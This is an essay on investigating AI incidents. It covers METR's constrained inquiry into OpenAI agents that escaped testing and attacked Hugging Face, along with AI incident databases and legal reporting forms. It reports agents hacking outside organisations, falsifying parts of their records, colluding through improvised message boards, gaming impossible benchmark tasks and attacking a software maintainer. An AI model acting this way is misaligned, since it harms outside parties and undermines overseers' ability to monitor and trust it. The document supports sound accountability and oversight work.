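On 29 July 2026, METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the attack: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

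METR's investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the main model, which was behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Cutting off access may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out replay experiments, the kind of experiment that later led Anthropic to revise its diagnosis of its own incidents. METR could therefore describe what the agents wrote and did, but could not test what would have made them stop.

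OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit, which gave METR about 285 transcripts. On a second visit, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them (OpenAI later traced six). Most of the activity METR had come to investigate was therefore missing from its data. OpenAI invited METR back a third time and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When METR repeated the test, it traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the larger set.

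The extra transcripts changed the findings. METR learned that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent. Its draft after the second visit had correctly warned that it might be missing important events.

People could not have read all this material. METR says the transcripts were often "many millions of tokens" long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). Even two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 100 hours. At that length, all 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours. METR therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

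These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. They made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Another, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the act. METR did not catch its analysts lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had.

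METR checked what it could by hand. An error rate from a random sample of the analysts' findings would have helped readers decide how far to trust the rest. A model from another developer could also have repeated part of the work if OpenAI had been willing to show it the transcripts.

Lack of time left other gaps. METR ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts but did not have time to read much of the output from three of them, including a search for agents evading security checks. It also could not establish why many of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down but did not examine the ends of their transcripts to confirm this.

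Some of the missing evidence may still exist. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using as a message board. OpenAI told METR that the replacement erased the messages and that no critical step was missing as a result. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that responders had preserved the old service's storage on 5 July. If that storage includes the messages, they still exist and METR never saw them. An investigator should find out whether it does, because OpenAI could then still release them.

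Responders can destroy evidence while trying to limit the damage. AI Investigations, a resource website for AI incident investigators, warns that stopping an agent can erase the evidence of what it was doing. It advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only as a last step.

### Questions outside the inquiry

METR listed what its agreement left out:

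- earlier incidents in training, where agents had used improvised message boards since May
- the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies
- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training

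Six of the seven questions METR could pursue resembled ones it had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the benchmark, which was a fair question. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement thus let METR trace causes into another organisation's benchmark, but not into OpenAI's training. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but METR could not investigate this further.

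OpenAI may have chosen the questions for reasons other than protecting itself. Tracing behaviour to its origins in training takes longer than six days, and OpenAI did examine its training in its own report, published the same day. But METR had not seen or checked that report, so the public had only OpenAI's account of the causes closest to the company's own decisions.

### OpenAI's list of causes

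OpenAI attributed its models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It named the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other models away from their goal. All three are plausible contributing factors, and listing three is an improvement on naming a single root cause.

None of the three is a decision by a person, but tracing the causes a little further back leads to some. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and it gave some agents enough computing time to run for days. An investigation that stops at "persistence" misses the decision to train for it, just as one that stops at the shop's uncapped refund tool misses who left it uncapped.

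The claims "rare" and "unexpected" also need evidence. An attack of this size on another company was certainly unusual, but OpenAI's own account includes improvised message boards in May and similar behaviour in training. Several researchers also told METR that the models had a general tendency to create such boards. The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who, according to Time magazine, said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The three conditions may often occur together, because a company testing a model's limits has reason to combine very hard tasks with generous computing time. An outside investigator could have checked how often this had happened before, but the agreement excluded that question.

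The way OpenAI presented its lessons suggests that remedies may have influenced the causes it named. Many parts of its plan begin with a need the incident showed, such as stronger isolation or broader monitoring, and then describe the changes OpenAI is making. A "need for monitoring" is a remedy worded as a finding. OpenAI also wrote that many of its methods for improving alignment "were in development well before the incident". Swedish investigators described similar cases to Lundberg and colleagues.

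But remedies can't explain why every cause is on the list. OpenAI plans to train agents to be more robust against messages from unverified channels, which addresses the third cause. The plan has no specific item on finding impossible tasks or limiting how long agents may work. If OpenAI had worked backwards from its remedies, it would probably have left those two causes out.

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff's response is a clearer case of remedies coming first. Its plan already included the new rules on who may pause and restart tests while a separate review of its handling of alignment incidents was still going on. These rules are probably useful whatever the review finds, and it would have been strange to wait. But OpenAI had not yet published an account of the causes, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the rules address them. If staff let the June test continue because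 they were afraid of delaying a release, for example, clearer rules about authority would help less than an assurance that nobody would suffer for stopping a test.

### How independent the inquiry was

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. The senator also noted that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts suggest how much activity the audit's terms may have excluded, though they don't contradict METR's findings.

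The letter included a question about whether OpenAI had refused METR any information. METR's account partly answers this. Early in August, METR proposed that OpenAI provide a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to put together. Two weeks later, OpenAI supplied transcripts that METR considered close to complete for the agreed period.

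Other critics objected to OpenAI's control over what METR could publish. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It could also decline to invite METR next time if it disliked the result.

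METR had addressed much of this in advance. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. It also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It said these concerns had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims. It also said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming with answers and data.

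This reply is candid, and the report contains too many embarrassing details to be a whitewash. But readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. The choice of questions matters more than the wording, because even an honest investigator can't answer a question that the agreement rules out. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it shows very little about how well OpenAI supervised them.

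### What a full inquiry would need

The day before it signed the agreement, METR published its own idea of what a thorough investigation would cover. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. To understand the origins of the behaviour, investigators would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes.

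The last of these questions would have been especially useful in OpenAI's case, because answering it requires an outsider to compare the remedies with the causes. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face inquiry was of this narrower kind.

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that comes closer to the proposal.

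| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Models | Investigators run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not specified in the announcement |
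| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees, who may share confidential information |
| Training | Automated searches of training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | Outside the agreed questions | Not specified in the announcement |

Permission to share confidential information may matter as much as the extra weeks. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider tend to say less, and the people who know why a company made a decision may have written down little of the reasoning.

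The agreement was useful before METR had reported anything. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its July search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident. A company that knows an outsider will examine its records has a reason to check them more thoroughly, even if the outsider finds nothing new.

Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but as of 23 November 2026 METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the Anthropic incidents. The page is incomplete, since it also omits the Hugging Face inquiry, but a report of this importance would probably have attracted attention. METR and Anthropic may have extended the investigation or may still be discussing what METR can publish.

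### Powers to compel evidence

All these inquiries depend on a company's consent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that the United States needs a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion.

The proposed model for AI investigations is the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Arizona. It can interview employees, hire outside experts, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. With similar powers, an AI investigator could have chosen its own dates for the Hugging Face inquiry, demanded the stored messages from before 6 July, and asked the on-call staff what they were thinking in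 June.

Legal powers would not remove every limit. A subpoena can't produce records that nobody kept, just as the Australian investigators could not recover a cockpit recording that didn't exist. The new body would also need a lot of computing power. METR used about $400,000 worth in six days. If the new body had to borrow the developer's own models to read the evidence, it would still depend on the developer.

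Arnold and Llerena propose safeguards for companies, including clear triggers for an investigation, protection for some confidential information, and a rule that each investigation be "bound to the incident". That rule needs careful wording, because if the law defined the incident as the attack between 7 and 13 July, a federal investigator could face the same gap as METR. A better rule would let investigators follow any cause of the incident, however early it arose, while keeping them out of the company's unrelated business.

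Most of the bills under discussion in 2026 would instead provide for audits, oversight or powers to halt models. Senator Blumenthal says his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require independent auditing and oversight. Six members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed that auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce check the security of the most powerful models. The Kill Switch Act, another federal proposal, would let the authorities halt AI models. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the California legislature advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations. Auditors might have noticed the weak isolation at OpenAI before the attack, but checking whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a different job from finding out, after they fail, who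 knew what and why nobody acted.

Congress can also investigate. TechSpot writer midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had begun an inquiry through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, and had sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Senate committees can subpoena documents that METR could not obtain, but they rarely have the staff to analyse a thousand transcripts, and politicians have their own reasons for stopping at a particular cause.

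### How to mark an imposed stop

Until investigators have such powers, they can at least disclose the limits on their work. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained at the top of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions.

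A company's power to veto reviews matters even for the reviews that are published, because the public doesn't see the vetoed ones. If companies blocked only unfavourable reviews, every published review could carry a true statement that nobody had interfered, and the collection would still be misleading. Announcing an inquiry and its terms at the start helps, since people will notice if no report follows. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced METR's involvement in advance.

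The second example involves much heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers can't weigh the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and which conclusions depend on it.

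An incident report could do the same for causes by showing where each branch of the search ended and what someone would need to continue it. A table for the Hugging Face inquiry might look like this.

| Where the search stopped | What stopped it | What could reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| How training produced the behaviour | The agreed questions | Wider terms or a legal order |
| What would have made the main model stop | OpenAI had locked the model away | Supervised replay experiments |
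| Messages from before 6 July | METR did not receive them | The preserved storage, if it includes them |
| Why leading agents stopped on 12 July | Lack of time | The ends of the transcripts and OpenAI's own logs |
| How OpenAI had trained and used the main model | Redaction of some details | OpenAI's permission to publish them |

The third column matters because these limits differ so much. More time would fill one gap, while filling another might require an Act of Congress.

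Sometimes an investigator can't even find out whom to ask. In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, after failing to get its code accepted. AI Investigations lists the case as "attribution blocked". Nobody has reliably identified the deployer, and people dispute how far the agent acted on its own.

An investigator who can't find the deployer may have to stop tracing several possible causes. The deployer may be the only person who has the agent's instructions, its transcript and a record of which model it used. Without them, an investigator can't rerun the incident, compare the model with others, or find out whether a person ordered the attack. The maintainer's decision to reject the code is easy to document, but it explains little, since maintainers reject code every day without such an attack following.

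Somebody who had told an agent to attack a volunteer would have good reason to stay hidden. We would therefore expect to see no one behind the agent whether or not it acted alone, so the absence of a visible person isn't evidence that it did. An investigation that ends at the agent because nothing beyond it is visible may miss the person who instructed it.

AI Investigations advises investigators to record missing evidence as a finding. A report on the Matplotlib case could put it like this:

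> An AI agent published a post attacking a Matplotlib maintainer after the project rejected its code. We could not reliably identify the deployer, so we do not know what instructions the agent had, which safeguards were in place, or whether a person ordered, edited or approved the post. We make no finding on whether the agent acted on its own, and we do not name it as the root cause. We stopped here because we lacked evidence, not because we judged earlier causes unimportant. Another investigator could continue with the agent's instructions and transcript. Account records from the services it used might also be enough, if those companies kept them and were willing or legally required to release them.

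Besides being honest, the final two sentences can help preserve the missing records. Companies often delete account records after a fixed period, so a report that names the missing ones soon after an incident gives someone a chance to ask the company to keep them.

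## What AI incident databases and reporting forms record about causes

Many people who look up an incident will read only a short database entry, not the investigation behind it. Its writer has only a few lines for the causes, so the entry's account of them also stops somewhere, often at a point nobody chose deliberately.

Several public collections cover AI incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit archive with human editors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers and classifies news stories automatically. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accepts submissions from the public. MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds its own classifications to existing incident records.

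### How editors write an entry

Anyone can send the AIID a source, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's announcement. An editor then attaches it to an existing incident or starts a new entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to start from a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice. It also warns that an institution may protect itself in its own account of who was responsible. The editors don't investigate incidents or rule on disputed facts, so the labels for the parties begin with "alleged".

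Each entry has four main fields, which would look roughly like this for the refund case.

| Field | Who or what belongs there | The refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained or supplied the AI | The company that trained the model |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system | The shop, and perhaps the customer |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Whoever suffered the harm or came close to it | The shop |
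| Implicated systems | Products, models and other technology involved | The model, the agent and perhaps the refund tool |

Three of these fields are about parties, one is about technology, and none is about causes. The editor can therefore record the missing cap only in the description, which should be about 500 characters long and also has to cover the event, the AI's role and the harm.

The deployer field can include users and attackers, so it combines two roles that an investigator would want to separate. If it listed both the shop and the customer, it would not show that the shop controlled the refund tool and the customer wrote the message.

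Editors use the counterfactual test only to decide whether an event belongs in the database. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. The refund qualifies because a human assistant would probably have checked with the manager. Nobody has to apply the test to anything else. The entry therefore shows that the AI was probably one of the causes, and Atherton and McGregor remind editors that it isn't necessarily the only one.

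Editors also have to consider causes when a similar incident happens again. They can file it as a "variant" of the first if it involves the same system, similar harms and "substantially similar causative factors". Suppose two shops using the same agent each lose £600 to a false claim of approval. One had no cap, and at the other an employee confirmed the payment without reading it. An editor with only news stories to go on might not know about this difference, and the first entry has no field for it.

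An entry can name several developers or deployers, and one organisation can be both. Atherton and McGregor discourage "Unknown" tags because they give no information about a party's role and distort the database's totals. They advise editors to use a general class such as "scammers" if the evidence supports it, and otherwise to leave the name out. This makes the database easier to search, but a missing name can then mean that nobody looked, that somebody looked and failed, or that there was no such party. In the Matplotlib case, the failure to identify the deployer is one of the most important facts about the incident. An editor could explain it in the optional notes, which mostly cover dates and other editorial decisions.

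The entry rules also affect what the database can show about safeguards. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm in the AIID. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. By the same reasoning, a shop whose £100 cap blocked a £600 refund would probably not get an entry. An investigator searching the database to learn how well caps work would mostly find shops without one.

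### Labels for causes

The AIID hosts several taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories for classifying incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. A researcher who counts causes with one of these taxonomies is therefore counting only the incidents that somebody has classified.

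The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy comes closest to describing why a system failed. It records the system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". For the refund agent, an annotator might record the model's misreading as a potential cause. The categories cover technical failures, so they would not show that two engineers had built the agent in a hurry.

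Another taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies the harm. MIT contributes one taxonomy for the type of risk, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and one for causes. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with "other" for cases that fit neither option.

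These questions look neutral, but the answers depend on where the person answering them stops tracing causes:

- A person who stops at the model's misreading would record an AI, unintentional, after deployment.
- A person who stops at a lying customer would record a human, intentional, after deployment.
- A person who stops at the training would record a human, unintentional, before deployment.

All three answers are defensible, and someone who saw only the codes might think they described three different incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also rates confidence in each classification and scores the severity of harm in ten categories. The confidence rating doesn't solve this problem, because somebody can be certain that the agent made an unintentional mistake after deployment without knowing why.

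The AIAAIC Repository once recorded even less about the parties. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, a conference poster that compares the fields of three databases, lists only "Operator(s)" under responsible parties for AIAAIC. For the AIID it lists the developer, the party responsible for the system and other named entities. A record of the refund case with just an operator field would have identified only the shop.

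The OECD's monitor has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the AI system's task, among others, but none for causes. AI generates a short summary of each event and an explanation of why it counts as an incident. If causes appear in this text at all, it is because the OECD defines an incident as harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and the explanation usually mentions one of the three.

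### The entries on the 2026 incidents

Readers can test these databases on the three sets of incidents in 2026 by comparing the entries with long investigations. For the AIID, the table uses the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) on OpenAI and *Incident 1627* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.7, both as they stood in late November, and *Incident 1633* (2026) on the AISI tests, as it stood on 5 September. The OECD column uses the monitor's summaries and explanations from July to September.

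| Incident | Developer and deployer in the AIID | Cause in the AIID description | Cause in the OECD entries | Factors in the investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI in both roles | A software vulnerability | Malfunction and failed containment | Cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, agents adopting one another's goals |
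| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic as developer; Anthropic and Irregular as deployers | None | Misconfiguration | Misconfiguration, biased reasoning, recklessness |
| AISI's tests | Anthropic and OpenAI as developers; AISI as deployer | None | None in the summary | Persistence, hard or misconfigured tasks, open internet access, monitoring not built for the tests, missing instructions |

The AIID's records of the parties involved were good because its editors listed developers and deployers separately. Many reporters wrote simply that an AI company's model had "gone rogue".

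The lists of parties still have gaps. A Reuters story attached to the OpenAI entry reports that the attack also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, but the entry lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. It lists the ExploitGym benchmark as a system but omits its developers, who had unintentionally supplied impossible tasks, from the parties. The website also joins the fields into a sentence that ends with "which harmed" and a list of names. In the AISI entry, this sentence suggests that software developers were harmed, although the description above it says that nobody had identified any harm.

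Causes are recorded in much less detail than the parties involved. The description of the Opus 4.7 incident doesn't mention the misconfiguration, even though sources attached to the entry do. The omission may have been wise, because the sources differ on who was responsible. WIRED's *Anthropic Says Claude Hacked Into 3 Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Irregular had misconfigured the machines. But in its original announcement, Anthropic had written only that "a misconfiguration" left the connection open, and blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. An editor's choice of source would therefore have determined whether the entry assigned the cause to Irregular alone or to both companies.

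Some entries link to fuller accounts. The AIID's editors attached an abridged version of Anthropic's September assessment to the entries on all four Anthropic incidents, so a careful reader of the Opus 4.7 entry can learn that the diagnosis had changed. By 24 November the OpenAI entry had twelve attached sources, including a New York Times story about employees' warnings, but OpenAI's investigation of 26 August and METR's, the two most detailed accounts of what the agents did and why, were not among them.

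A description can also preserve an early interpretation of events. According to the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's research model "stopped after recognizing that the host was real". That happened in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model usually continued. A reader could therefore easily mistake a lucky outcome for a reliable safeguard.

### Several entries for one event

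The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the OpenAI incident. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July, attributes the attack to a malfunction. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from a week later, adds four more platforms and identifies the AI system as ChatGPT, a consumer product that OpenAI had not been testing. *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026), from the end of August, combines the incident with a warning from more than 100 technology companies about cyberattacks.

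Two entries on Anthropic's incidents record different kinds of cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), from 30 July, states that the AI system's "use" led directly to the harm. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, from 1 September, gives the cause as a "malfunction" due to misconfiguration. The type of harm also changes, from human rights and reputation to property and reputation. A researcher counting malfunctions in the monitor would get a different total depending on which entry they kept.

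The September entry was incomplete when it appeared, because Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its diagnosis the day before. A copy of the entry from 2 September still gives misconfiguration as the cause. That copy is a week older than Anthropic's full assessment, so it can't show whether the OECD later changed the entry. If the entry gave a date beside the cause, readers could at least see that the diagnosis came from an early stage of the inquiry.

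In August, OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) merged the AISI incident with a separate one involving a Meta model, and credited the British institute with revealing both. The monitor also split a different incident into three entries.

The AIID divides the incidents into entries differently from the OECD. It has one entry for OpenAI's incident, four for Anthropic's and one for AISI's, although the total of six is the same as for the OECD entries described here.

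According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins, or how to count the same failure across many deployments of one model. The answer depends partly on which branch of causes an investigator follows. If the refund model misleads a hundred shops, an investigator at the developer may see one fault, while each shop's investigator sees a separate missing cap.

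### What researchers have learned from the records

The databases have grown quickly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, several of whom edit the AIID, drew on more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* counted 279 new incidents between the start of 2025 and when it was written. At that rate, editors can't spend weeks on the causes of each incident.

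Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), concentrating on cases with a recorded public response. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how serious the harm was. Naming the right parties in a database is useful, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will fix the problem.

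That study had about five reports per incident on average, but reports on the same incident are often not independent, which limits their use for checking one account against another. The Opus 4.7 entry had sixteen attached sources in November. Twelve were news stories about the same announcement by Anthropic, so they are closer to one independent source than to twelve. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases also usually lack the transcripts and internal records that investigators would need to trace causes further.

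Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Simon Mylius used language models to infer possible causes of AI incidents from press reports and build fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the harm and traces the conditions behind it, showing where one condition was enough and where several had to occur together. In the refund case, the tree would show that the loss required both a mistaken agent and an uncapped tool.

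This takes little effort to produce hypotheses, and investigators can use a good fault tree to find branches they have neglected. But a model may fill gaps in the reporting with causes that are common elsewhere. For example, it could reasonably infer from a news story about the refund that the shop had trained its staff badly, although nothing in the story supported this. Readers need to know which boxes came from evidence and which from the model's general knowledge.

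Researchers could test the method on Anthropic's incidents by giving a language model only the news stories from July, asking it for the likely causes, and comparing its answer with the September assessment. The model would have to be trained before September so that its training data could not include the assessment. The result would support the method if the model suggested biased reasoning as a cause, rather than only repeating the first diagnosis of misconfiguration.

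Better categories would also help. *Towards an AI Incident & Response Framework* (Uba, 2025) separates an incident's cause from its locus, or where it arose. But someone still has to find out what to put in each category. Sidhu and colleagues cite Turri and Dzombak (2023) for the point that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself.

### Which incidents companies have to report

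The company involved usually fills in the official form. It has evidence that an AI Incident Database editor can't get, such as transcripts and training records, but also more reason to stop tracing at a cause that suits it.

Mandatory reporting forms record causes only for incidents that the law requires someone to report. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These harms must have already happened, so near misses don't count. An investigator could learn a lot from the AISI incident, but it would probably fall outside the definition, because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

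California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

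The fourth kind requires no harm, but it excludes behaviour during tests designed to bring it out. In the AISI incident, the model deceived outsiders, not its developer, so the incident probably wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face incident is more debatable. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of the record, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. Lawyers could still argue about whether the falsified records were meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and how much they increased the risk of catastrophe.

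The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that threshold.

Some researchers at CSET argue for mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, because small harms can add up and other dangerous industries study near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues note that officials might have to read many reports by hand. A short form for near misses and a longer one for serious harm would reduce that work, but somebody would have to decide which near misses deserved the longer form.

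### What the forms ask

The European Commission's template has two questions about causes for the first report: "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The company can leave firm conclusions about root causes to a final report.

Waiting makes sense because the deadlines are short. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The organisations in the 2026 incidents needed much longer to produce their fuller accounts:

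- OpenAI published its investigation 37 days after linking its agents to the attack.
- Anthropic published its revised diagnosis 47 days after finding its first three incidents.
- AISI published its alignment investigation 87 days after detecting the activity.

If Anthropic had filed a report after fifteen days and nobody had asked for another, the official record would have traced the causes no further than the misconfiguration. Anthropic later explained that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing quickly was the right choice, because the affected organisations needed to know. But a regulator should treat the first account of causes as provisional and check that the final report explains any change.

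The Commission's questions could also be better worded. Asking what went wrong "with the system" directs attention to the technology, and asking for "the likely cause" invites a single answer. The shop could answer both with "the model misread a message" without mentioning the missing cap on refunds, since the refund tool had worked as configured. The question "Which conditions and decisions made this more likely or worse?" would take no longer to read and be harder to answer with a single fault.

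The draft EU code of practice that called for a root cause analysis went further than the template's first questions. It also called for the "chain of events" behind an incident, as Ezell and colleagues reported. A chain would at least show some of the steps between the model's error and the loss. But a company could meet both requirements by tracing a single line of causes back to one root cause, as a team using the five whys might.

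The OECD's proposed common framework for incident reports comes closer to what an investigator needs. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. The shop could use it to record the misreading, the uncapped tool and the customer's false claim together. But the OECD's own monitor has no such fields, perhaps because news stories seldom contain enough information to fill them.

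Even this form could make it easy to stop tracing causes too soon. A company that ticks "human error" for the engineers who left out the cap may feel it has explained the incident. A follow-up question about what made the error likely would take the reporter at least one step further, to the rush before Christmas or the advice in the wrong chapter of the manual.

Sidhu and colleagues identify a more general disagreement behind these differences. Some people want a report to contain enough evidence for a causal analysis, while others want it only to show whether the incident needs one. The second kind is enough for a regulator with its own investigators. If nobody investigates afterwards, the company's first answer may be the only account of the causes.

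### The case for leaving causes out

AI incident databases were built largely to count incidents and alert people to them, so it may seem unfair to criticise them for not investigating causes. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* advises collectors to let their goals determine what they record. The AI Incident Database is meant to help engineers, product developers and others learn how AI systems have gone wrong in the real world, so that they can avoid similar mistakes. An entry about one shop's loss is a useful warning to another shop that plans to use an AI agent for refunds, even if the entry doesn't give the cause.

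Alerts need to go out quickly, often before the causes are known. Editors at the AI Incident Database created the OpenAI entry on 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack and five weeks before the company published its investigation. Waiting for the causes would have delayed the warning. Recording a wrong cause can also do more harm than leaving the field blank. For example, a reader who sees "misconfiguration" may conclude that better network settings would solve the whole problem.

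These are good reasons not to make editors diagnose incidents, but they don't justify leaving out causes that others have already investigated. Engineers need to know what made a mistake likely so they can avoid repeating it, and editors need the same information to decide whether an incident is a variant. The databases could still work as quickly as they do now if the fields for causes stayed empty until there were findings to record.

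### Three fields for the end of the search

An entry could use three added fields to record where a search for causes stopped: the contributing factors and the evidence for each, where the search stopped on each branch, and why it stopped there. Editors should date each version and keep the old ones. For the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the fields might read as follows.

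| Field | As of 30 July 2026 | As of 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors and evidence | Open internet access (both companies' machines and logs were open to checking); no stated limits on where to search (Anthropic's judgement, untested) | The same factors, plus biased reasoning and recklessness (replay experiments and comparisons with other models) |
| Where the search stopped | At the misconfigured test | At the model's training on one branch, and at the misunderstanding with Irregular on the other |
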